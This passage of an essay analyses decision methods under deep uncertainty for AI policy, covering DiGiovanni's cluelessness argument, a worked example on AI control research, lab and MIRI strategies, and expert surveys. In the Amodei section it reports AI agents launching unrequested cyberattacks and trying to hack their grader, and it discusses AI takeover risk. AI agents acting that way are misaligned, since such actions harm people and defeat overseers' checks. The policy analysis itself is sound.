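DiGiovanni supports the third premise partly by pointing to unfamiliar mechanisms, such as the development of superintelligence, the settlement of space and possible interactions with other universes. He also points to past reversals. In an *AMA* ("ask me anything" session) in July 2026, he cited campaigns against eating beef, which looked clearly good for animals until campaigners realised that people might switch to smaller animals, so that more animals would suffer. Another participant mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life.

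A questioner in the same session doubted that the record was so bad. They argued that those who raised the alarm about AI had misjudged a known risk, because people had been warning since at least 2011 that publicity about a danger can attract people to it. They also thought effective altruists had mostly refined old ideas over the previous decade and found few new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about such risks only vaguely, and had underrated them because they had not pictured the specific chain of events. This is plausible, but it makes the third premise very hard to test, because almost any misjudged risk becomes evidence for it if vague knowledge counts as unawareness.

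DiGiovanni adapts expected value to unawareness by replacing the single number with an interval. The decision-maker calculates the action's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the details of the outcomes. If the results range from a to b, the action is better than a guaranteed payoff of a and worse than a guaranteed payoff of b, but the decision-maker cannot rank it against a guaranteed payoff in between.

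Two intervals can overlap even when one action is clearly better. If the preparations in Prepare reduced its value by 1 point instead of 2, its expected value would run from 1.7 to 15.2 instead of 0.7 to 14.2. These intervals overlap, but the revised version is 1 point better under every credence. DiGiovanni therefore compares two actions under each set of assumptions separately, as maximality does, and calls them incomparable if neither is better under every set.

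### An AI safety project that changes sign

DiGiovanni applies this method to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He considers four long-run futures. In three of them, rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans settle space and lock in their values. The fourth covers everything else. The project's value is:

sum over the four futures of (change in the future's probability × value of that future)

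He calls his inputs wild guesses. The project might reduce the chance of the rogue-AI future by 2 percentage points or increase it by 1. A future under rogue AI might be worth anything from 0 to 1, and one under benevolent humans from 0.2 to 2. He then picks three pairs of estimates within such ranges:

| What changes | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the future under benevolent humans: 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
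| Chance of rogue AI: falls or rises by 0.5 points, with a matching change in "everything else" | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Chance of benevolent humans: rises by 0.2 or 0.04 points, with the rest going to "everything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the project takes 2 points of probability from rogue AI. Benevolent humans gain 1 point, malevolent humans gain 0.1, and everything else gains 0.9. The rogue-AI future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and everything else 0, so the better case is:

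−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

For the project to break even, the benevolent future must be worth 1.42, about twice as much as the future under rogue AI, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans.

The calculation shows that the sign can change within these ranges, but not that the ranges are reasonable. In the worse case of the first pair, a universe run by rogue AI is worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent humans. Many readers will reject that outright, but the other two reversals don't depend on it. The second requires only that control research could backfire, perhaps by making companies complacent about misalignment or speeding up AI development, and policymakers should take that possibility seriously.

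### Acting on a best guess

Critics reply that people have to choose something. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, compares the situation to having a gun against one's temple, where one has to act however uncomfortable it is to state a precise credence. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to prefer one option over another, and that people can still decide on other grounds, such as honesty or loyalty. He objects to a precise number because picking it would be arbitrary, however easy it might be to name one.

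Gregory Lewis offers a better argument for best guesses. Good forecasters beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions without listing every way events could unfold, so similar judgments about the long-run effects of an action should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, while the long-run future may not. Intuitions about it might depend on something other than the truth, such as which scenarios people find interesting. If so, a best guess is one more piece of evidence, and nobody knows how much weight it deserves.

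This seems right about the next million years, for which nobody has a forecasting record, but it is less persuasive about the next ten years. Forecasts about AI that have been scored are few and their results are mixed, but they give us some evidence of how far to trust a guess about p.

Others argue that the unknown effects cancel out. If people have no idea whether the consequences they have missed are good or bad, perhaps they should treat them as zero on average and decide based on what they can foresee. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way a scale will tip is different from knowing that it is balanced. Suppose campaigners for AI welfare discover that misaligned AI could exploit human sympathy to gain power. This might be a reason to expect other undiscovered dangers too. Even if the unknown effects had seemed exactly balanced before the discovery, it would be a remarkable coincidence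 if they still seemed balanced after it.

A question posted in the *AMA* on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tested this answer with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey, there is another equally biased towards black. Someone who draws a coin does not know its bias but should still have a credence of exactly 1/2 that it will land grey. DiGiovanni agreed, but thinks there are reasons to doubt that an action's unknown effects are symmetrical in the same way. For example, people may be more likely to notice possibilities that favour what they already want to do.

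Claude then asked whether such biases justify a range of limited width or an unlimited one. If the range is limited, an action with a big enough foreseeable advantage could still be justified, and the third premise would not hold for every pair of actions.

### Money pumps and deference

People who treat options as incomparable may also be vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave them worse off overall. Suppose the government's credences range from 0.1 to 0.6 and it plans to choose Restrict. A lobbyist persuades it to switch to Spread, which maximality allows because neither option is better on every credence in the range. A second lobbyist then persuades it to switch back to a version of Restrict that is 1 point worse than the original, which maximality also allows. The government ends up 1 point worse off, on every credence, than if it had ignored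 both lobbyists.

DiGiovanni answers that the argument relies on *decision-tree separability*, roughly the principle that a later choice should not depend on the path that led to it. A government that remembers having had the cheaper version of Restrict can refuse the second switch without violating its preferences. This works well for a person with a good memory but is harder for a government whose ministers change, although the next minister could learn from a written plan what the government gave up.

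The objection from *deference* says that people should respect what they would prefer if they knew more. Caspar Hare's 2010 example can be adapted to AI policy. Two sealed envelopes contain orders, one to carry out Restrict and the other to carry out Spread, and a fair coin decides which order goes in which envelope. Someone then improves whatever is in the left envelope by 1 point. The left envelope now looks better, since each policy is equally likely to be in either envelope and only the left one has the extra point. But an adviser who looked inside would find either an improved Restrict on the left and Spread on the right, or an improved Spread on the left and Restrict on the right. With the range from 0.1 to 0.6, the adviser would have no preference in either case. The government must either ignore an adviser who knows more or pass up the extra point.

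DiGiovanni responds that such principles don't show which option has better expected consequences, and so can't justify an impartial preference. But *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, published in August 2026, points out that his first premise is about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and argues that people may reach this verdict indirectly. That makes it harder for him to dismiss principles about deferring to such an evaluator. He has since said that his argument does not strictly depend on deferring to an idealised self, although his published version of the premise relies heavily on it.

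At most, the two objections show that a government should rank Restrict and Spread somehow. It would still lack a good reason for any particular ranking.

### Sandwiches and superintelligence

Unawareness also affects ordinary life. Nobody can list every way a meal might kill them, yet people eat without worrying about it. Critics conclude that unawareness should not prevent decisions about the long-run future, since it doesn't prevent ordinary ones.

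DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. People know how food and bodies work and have a long record of eating lunch safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer. For impartial altruists, he argues, different ways of filling them in give different answers. One entrant in an essay contest on his argument objected that people cannot measure what they are unaware of, so nobody can know that sandwiches involve less of it. This objection goes too far, because billions of lunches eaten without harm are good evidence that no common hidden danger exists, and there is no similar record for superintelligence.

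Greaves raises a harder version of the problem. Choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, and most people accept that they must use their judgment. Someone paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell. Greaves concludes that either altruists worry too much about arbitrariness, or the three conditions for complex cluelessness do not fully explain what troubles them. DiGiovanni could say that a choice of degree has a narrower range of plausible values. That may be true, but he would be judging the width of the ranges without a precise way to measure them.

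### The contest of August 2026

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, brought many of these objections together in its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). It invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument and received 76. Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself judged them. They awarded several prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

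One prize-winning essay accepted imprecise credences and tried to show that they still rule out some actions. It used the fact that if an action is not the best on any credence, then under standard assumptions some lottery over other actions beats it on all of them. Do nothing is such an action in the worked example. Suppose the government uses a random number to choose Prepare with a 90% chance and Spread with a 10% chance. The lottery's expected value is:

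0.9 × (−2 + 27p) + 0.1 × (30 − 110p) = 1.2 + 13.3p

This is positive whatever p is, so the government can reject Do nothing even when its range starts at 0.05.

The result contradicts DiGiovanni's claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, provided that people can identify such actions in practice and accept lotteries as options. But it gives little help in choosing among Restrict, Spread and Prepare, because each is the best option on some credences. A judge objected that being best on one credence is very weak support for an action that looks terrible on others. A parliament would also find it hard to explain why it had used a lottery to decide on the release of powerful AI.

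Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. Under maximality, a single dissenting credence can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding suggested measuring the strength of a preference by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. With a range from 0.1 to 0.6, this gives a preference of 0.47 for Prepare over Spread, but only 0.02 for Restrict over Prepare.

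These numbers are more informative than simply calling the options incomparable. However, because expected value is linear in p in this example, comparing midpoints gives the same ranking as setting p to 0.35, the middle of its range. The method therefore reintroduces a best guess, and the ranking depends on limits that nobody can set precisely. If the top of the range falls from 0.6 to 0.55, for example, Prepare ranks above Restrict.

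### Ways to act despite cluelessness

DiGiovanni argues that people who reject his conclusion should decide which premise is wrong, because the answer affects what they should do. Those who think they can ignore effects they are clueless about should arguably focus on near-term problems. Those who trust their best guesses should include even the strangest considerations in those guesses. Those who favour saving money until they know more should actually save it.

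*Bracketing* means ignoring the effects one is clueless about. A donor might argue for buying bednets because they clearly save lives in the next few years and their later effects give no usable reason either way. DiGiovanni's main objection is that people can divide up the effects in many ways. A ministry could count only the cheaper services that Spread would bring and choose it, or could just as well count only the help that released models would give to criminals and reject it.

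Another contest winner tried to solve this by asking how an action affects each person. Under the proposed rule, one should take an action if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring people for whom one can't tell. Dividing the effects by person is principled because altruists care about people. But an action now can change who is born, so it is unclear whom to compare. Even if philosophers solved that, most large policies would clearly help some people and clearly harm others, and the rule would give no way to choose between those policies.

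DiGiovanni prefers to set aside all impartial consequences and act on other moral reasons, such as honesty, compassion and care for the people close to us, an approach he developed in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). His argument about cluelessness does not undermine these reasons, because they do not depend on adding up every consequence. He also considers it less arbitrary to separate impartial consequences from other moral reasons than to separate some consequences from others. For AI policy, though, such reasons give only partial guidance. Honesty requires a company to report its safety tests accurately, but it does not determine whether a government should license the company.

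Saving money and doing research look safer, since they let people act later with more knowledge. DiGiovanni thinks even these fail as ways to improve the total consequences. Someone who saves may encourage others to save too, so that nobody pays for an urgent project that would have succeeded. Someone who studies a question may become attached to a plan that is worse than what they would otherwise have done.

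*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, an essay from August 2026, expresses doubt that people are completely clueless. If they could in principle learn enough to escape cluelessness, trying to learn would seem better than acting at random. Learning can go wrong in any field, and it is unclear why impartial altruism should be so different.

The essay concedes that learning can cause trouble when credences are imprecise, because new information sometimes widens their range, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose an expert who knows the ceiling writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. The government sees the coin land with "high" facing up, but cannot tell which side is heads. Before the toss, its credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now it knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the ceiling is high, so its credence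 in heads must match its credence in a high ceiling, which runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

This is odd, but it doesn't show that research into AI is usually pointless. DiGiovanni's doubts about research depend on tiny influences over an enormous future. He accepts that better theories and much more evidence could in principle end some cluelessness, though he thinks they would have to capture an extraordinary number of factors. Some readers have changed their plans in response to his argument. One, who works on animal welfare, commented on the essay that they would otherwise have been much more likely to work on AI safety.

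### When the goal is limited

A government does not have to be an impartial altruist. The government in the worked example is choosing a ten-year policy, and it can judge that policy by how safe and prosperous its people are, without counting every other consequence. It can be clueless about the policy's overall consequences without being clueless about this narrower goal. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgment about limited goals when they understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success with similar problems.

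AI policy meets these conditions only in part. Economists understand a good deal about how licences affect competition, and regulators have long experience with licensing, but nobody has experience of containing a superintelligence. Considering only the near term doesn't remove the problem, because DiGiovanni extends his doubts to events in the next five to ten years if AI advances quickly enough.

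Suppose the government's credence in a high ceiling, p, ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, and the chance that containment works could be anything from 30% to 80%. If that chance is 30%, Prepare is worth −2 + 4.5p, which is −1.55 when p is 0.1. Prepare therefore no longer beats Do nothing across the whole range of estimates, so the government can't reject Do nothing in favor of Prepare.

But the government knows the source of this problem and can investigate it. A trial of its licensing system might show that containment has at least a 65% chance of success, in which case Prepare would again beat Do nothing at every credence from 0.1 to 0.6. A study of the ceiling with 80% accuracy would also narrow the choice. If it found a high ceiling, the range for p would become about 0.31 to 0.86, and Prepare would beat Spread throughout that range. If it found a low ceiling, the range would become about 0.03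 to 0.27, and Prepare would beat Restrict throughout.

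## Which methods AI strategists use, and why they disagree

Unlike the government in the worked example, AI strategists almost never write down their payoffs and apply a rule to them in public. They publish plans with reasons, so a reader has to infer the method by asking what would change the plan. For example, if the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 2%, a strategist who weights outcomes by probability should reconsider, but one who rejects any option with an intolerable worst case should not, because the worst case is still possible.

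### What the laboratories have published

Anthropic described a portfolio approach in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. The company didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned research that would be useful in each of three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes a lot of research. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make such systems safe, and Anthropic's job would be to produce evidence of this and raise the alarm.

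These scenarios differ in how hard AI is to make safe, but all of them allow for very capable AI, so the portfolio did not hedge against uncertainty about the ceiling on AI capability. It also suited research better than it suited the decision to train a new model, because a company must either train the model or postpone training.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes that there is no "human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people. It treats timing as much less certain, so it favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. The plan therefore holds up whether powerful AI arrives early or late, but it still depends on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive. This is a small weakness, since monitoring a model and controlling who can use its dangerous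 abilities would also be sensible for a system that stalled at human level.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole AI industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

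He also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous systems. Today's models provide plenty of evidence about how training succeeds and fails. This is an argument from quasi-option value, because it bases the value of waiting on how much there is to learn.

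### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone training further if needed.

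Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small either way because the company's other research continues.

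A second measure, which may achieve more, is to delay using new models for AI research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk. Waiting slows research only a little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

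Two or three days is a fair estimate of the time that the training delay gives the rest of the world, but Anthropic wanted the delay so that it could improve security. If better security prevents the theft of the model's weights, the six-week delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

The method behind the decision is harder to identify, but it resembles a safety standard that each model has to meet, combined with a condition for stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He is right that a payoff table should not treat catastrophe as a state of the world. The table should still include how capable AI could become, and he plans for highly capable AI. He considers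 a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, interprets the same behaviour as expected-value reasoning. Suppose a good outcome has an 80% chance if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. But this comparison leaves out how Anthropic's participation affects everyone else. Now suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of finishing first, and its presence makes competitors hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome if one of them wins from 60% to 50%. Staying in the race then gives a 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60% chance of a good outcome, the same as leaving. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company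 can do more to raise the industry's standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody can answer that from an essay, but the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access might be able to.

### MIRI and the case for a halt

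The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, expects AI to go far beyond human ability and thinks the likely result is human extinction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four paths. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. *Light-Touch* leaves most decisions to companies. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. Under *Off Switch and Halt*, countries jointly build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them, possibly for decades. MIRI's researchers rate the risks as follows:

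| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They conclude that every path except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They rate Off Switch and Halt at least as safe as each alternative on all four risks. It therefore dominates the alternatives, and a decision-maker who accepts these ratings hardly needs a method to choose.

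The halt's dominance depends partly on the ratings leaving out three drawbacks that Barnett and Scher list separately: a halt would be difficult to implement, would not be a complete strategy and would slow the benefits of AI. The ratings are also for a halt that works, but a government can only attempt one. If some countries stopped while a secret project continued elsewhere, the risks of war and loss of control might no longer be low. Someone could therefore accept every rating in the table and still reject the attempt.

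MIRI's *Summary*, from April 2026, recommends that governments start with the off switch if a halt is politically impossible for now, so that they can stop later. During a long halt, narrow AI systems for medicine and biology could continue.

The AI Futures Project wants something similar but spells out what to do if it fails. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing. This is an adaptive pathway whose trigger is the failure of the talks. Lifland also rejects Amodei's apparent hope that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American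 lead over China.

### Funders and governments

Coefficient Giving's worldview diversification is still the clearest example of deliberate hedging. Because the worldviews differ mainly over values, Coefficient Giving can use the method without taking a position on the ceiling.

Governments say the least about how they decide. The European Union comes closest to stating a method, with the milder form of precaution behind its code of practice. The United States restricts chip exports and has a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the White House's moves towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline is close to a no-regret measure because it costs little and could defuse a crisis however capable AI becomes.

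The next American decision may be how much freedom to leave the states, which Lotz says have led AI regulation so far. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. This would preserve states' option to add rules if evidence pointed to a high ceiling, but not their option to go below the federal minimum if it pointed to a low one.

The table below classifies the main strategists by their published reasoning. The methods are inferences, except where a strategist names one.

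| Actor | Ceiling assumed | Closest method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Probably high | Hedging across levels of difficulty | A portfolio of safety research |
| Amodei, November 2026 | High | A safety standard, with a condition for stopping | Slow down without halting |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Above human level | Robustness to timing | Safety measures that are quick to apply |
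| Coefficient Giving | No single assumption | Worldview diversification | Fund several causes |
| Barnett and Scher, MIRI | High | A limit on acceptable risk | Build an off switch, then halt |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | High | Forecasting and an adaptive plan | Pause, negotiate, resume slowly if talks fail |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Near human level in many tasks | Robustness, with limits on coercion | Resilience |
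| Winter and Bullock | Unknown | Keeping options open | Build the capacity to regulate |
| European Union | Not stated | Mild precaution | Rules for general-purpose AI |
| United States government | Not stated | None stated | Export controls and voluntary commitments |

No AI strategist discussed here uses minimax regret by name. Dominitz and Manski come closest, but they do not use it to choose an AI policy. Some strategists may reason this way without the label. Frelinger and Mueller try to limit the worst outcome whichever course AI takes, but minimax regret requires comparing each option with the best one available, which they don't do.

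### What surveys of experts show

A good survey could show whether experts disagree about the direction of a policy's effect or only its size, but the early ones do little to separate the two. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. The think tank shared a summary of the results only on request. One organiser later pointed out that the survey predates ChatGPT and the political openings that followed, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

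In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support in 2023 for measures such as outside audits and risk assessments before a model's release. Their 51 respondents came from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. The most disputed proposal was that laboratories should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and 16.2% disagreed with it. Some of them may have thought it harmful, and others pointless or too vague.

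*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security. Their ratings varied most for work on putting safety mechanisms into practice, and less for work on evaluating risks. Three of the ten most disputed topics were about hardware and infrastructure security. This fits the worked example, where doubts about whether restrictions can be enforced change the choice as easily as doubts about the ceiling do.

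*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* comes closest to showing a disagreement about sign. It asked 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk to rate, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), how their community should change the resources it gives each problem. People using AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI taking over scored −0.14. Respondents who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

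Respondents who voted for fewer resources did not necessarily think the work does harm, so that split may not reflect a difference in beliefs. One critic in the comments suggested that some respondents had divided a fixed budget, which forced them to mark something down, while others had voted to expand everything. Critics also noted that the sample under-represented MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. Even within this narrow sample, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Respondents' expected dates for AGI account for only about 6% of the variation in these estimates (the correlation was −0.25).

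A survey of national security practitioners is more revealing because it asked about both the risk of catastrophe they expected and the risk they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents put the risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* gives the figure as 61% and defines the limit as the risk at which a respondent would stop pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the sample size as 111 people.

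This comes closer than the other surveys to separating beliefs from values, but the 61% figure still combines them. A person who expects a 4% risk and accepts 3% gives the same answer as one who expects 40% and accepts 30%. Better evidence of safety might reassure the second person and leave the first opposed. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, so it is worth checking how the researchers chose their sample and worded their questions, but that support is not a reason to dismiss the result.

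*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies weaknesses of expert surveys, including the effects of wording, the choice of respondents and respondents' tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. A more basic problem for studying methods is that surveys mostly record conclusions. Two experts might both support licensing, one based on expected value and the other on precaution, and they would react differently to the same new evidence.

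Published plans do contain reasons, but the writers chose those reasons to suit an audience. A company may stress safety to attract staff, and a government may stress competition to win votes. Even an honest strategist may reach a decision by intuition and work out the argument afterwards.

### The swap test

One way to find out why two strategists disagree is to exchange parts of their reasoning. First keep each person's method and swap their credences. Then restore the credences and swap the methods. In the worked example, the choices at two different credences in a high ceiling are:

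| Method | Credence 0.15 | Credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Spread | Restrict |
| Minimax regret | Prepare | Prepare |
| Maximin, measured against doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose Anna and Ben both use expected value. Anna, whose credence is 0.15, chooses Spread, and Ben, whose credence is 0.6, chooses Restrict. They would swap policies if they swapped credences, so their dispute is about beliefs, and research on the ceiling could settle it. Carla has the same credence as Anna but uses minimax regret, so she chooses Prepare. She and Anna would swap policies if they swapped methods, so their dispute is about methods. Research on the ceiling would bring them to agree only if it moved Anna's credence far enough for her to choose Prepare too.

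Ben and Carla differ in both ways, so exchanging only one can mislead. If Ben adopted Anna's sceptical credence about AI, he would switch from Restrict to Spread and want far less restriction than Carla does. An observer who knew only that Carla wanted less restriction than Ben might be wrong to conclude that she was more sceptical than he was.

The credences in the test must cover every relevant fact. If Dev agrees with Ben that a high ceiling has a 60% chance but thinks containment has only a 20% chance of working, doing nothing has the highest expected value given Dev's credences. Someone who swapped only Dev's and Ben's credences in a high ceiling would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the two disagree because they use different methods.

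A dispute that is entirely about beliefs can also last for years, because beliefs are much harder to change than to exchange on paper. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts read texts about AI safety, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most received the texts well, and concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show a real effect.

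### Normal technology and AI 2027

The two camps start from different forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades.

If AI 2027 gave a high ceiling a credence of 0.1, expected value would favor Spread. The AI Futures Project's own writing suggests that its members would move some way in that direction. They agree that if AI stayed limited and had little autonomy, monitoring and other ordinary controls might work indefinitely. But they also argue that even without superintelligence, society would face systems as able as the brightest humans, many times faster and available in any number. Enough of those systems could defeat a country's institutions, so part of the dispute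 is whether "near human level" is a low ceiling.

If Narayanan and Kapoor had a credence of 0.9 but still doubted enforcement, giving containment a 20% chance of working, Spread would be worth −69 and Restrict −2, so they should do nothing. Persuading them about superintelligence would therefore end their support for open models without winning their support for a ban. To win that, AI 2027 would also have to persuade them that a ban could work.

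The camps do disagree about method. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, and contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are hardly better grounded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one.

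Its members compare the argument to reasoning from early 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to act on because predicting one required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. They object to treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That is a strong objection to ignoring a risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not ignore this one. They want research, early warnings and resilience, and they oppose restrictions based on the unproven risk alone.

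Strategists' recommendations depend less on their decision methods than on their beliefs. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted expected value and put the probability of a high ceiling below 0.23, they would still choose Spread. If AI 2027 adopted the rule that a policy should at least do no harm if its assumptions fail, it would have to give up early restrictions and settle for something like Prepare, along with the measures in the joint statement. The dispute is therefore mainly about facts, including whether restrictions can be enforced. That helps to explain why the two camps agree on so much, and why the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies".

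### Bostrom and MIRI

In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice can be to launch a superintelligence immediately, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. One can test whether MIRI's greater pessimism explains this difference by entering a pessimistic starting risk in the model and leaving everything else unchanged.

Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The table compares starting risks of 5% and 95%, both chosen for illustration. It also compares two goals: more years of life for people alive today, and humanity's long-term survival when other dangers pose a 0.1% risk to it each year.

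| Goal | Starting risk | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Years of life for existing people | 5% | None | 5% |
| Years of life for existing people | 95% | 15 years | 18.6% |
| Humanity's survival | 5% | 16 years | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival | 95% | 44 years | 0.9% |

If MIRI's pessimism is right, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about 15 years. If safety research removed only 1% of the risk each year, the wait would be 31 years, which is the length of some of the halts MIRI has in mind. So different beliefs could explain much of the disagreement about whether to stop now.

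No change in the starting risk would resolve the disagreement about when to resume AI development. In the model, resuming after those 31 years is acceptable even at a 69% chance of killing everyone, because further waiting would save too few of the people then alive. Barnett and Scher want justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophe.

MIRI sets a limit on acceptable risk and Bostrom maximises expected value, but this difference in method need not be why they disagree. The table shows that maximising expected value also produces a strict limit on risk, of about 0.9%, when the goal is humanity's survival. MIRI could therefore defend a long halt with Bostrom's method and a different view of whose interests count. Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter, so their overall views may be closer than their published arguments.

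### Optionality and precaution

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate and then wait for evidence, while supporters of precaution want restrictions before it arrives. Suppose two officials both have a credence of 0.3 in a high ceiling. One uses expected value and chooses Prepare, worth 6.1, over Restrict, worth 4. The other thinks that, with no new policy, a high ceiling would leave the world 100 points worse off than a low one. This official uses maximin and so chooses Restrict. If the two officials swapped methods, each would make the other's choice.

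Few real disputes are this tidy, because many supporters of precaution doubt that a warning would come in time. If a timely warning is unlikely enough, expected value also favours Restrict. Asking people whether they would still restrict now if they were certain of a timely warning helps show whether they disagree because of this belief or because of their decision method. With a certain warning, Prepare is worth 11.5, so the expected-value official should wait. The maximin official should still restrict, because the high-ceiling world would be at −57 under Prepare and −40 under Restrict.

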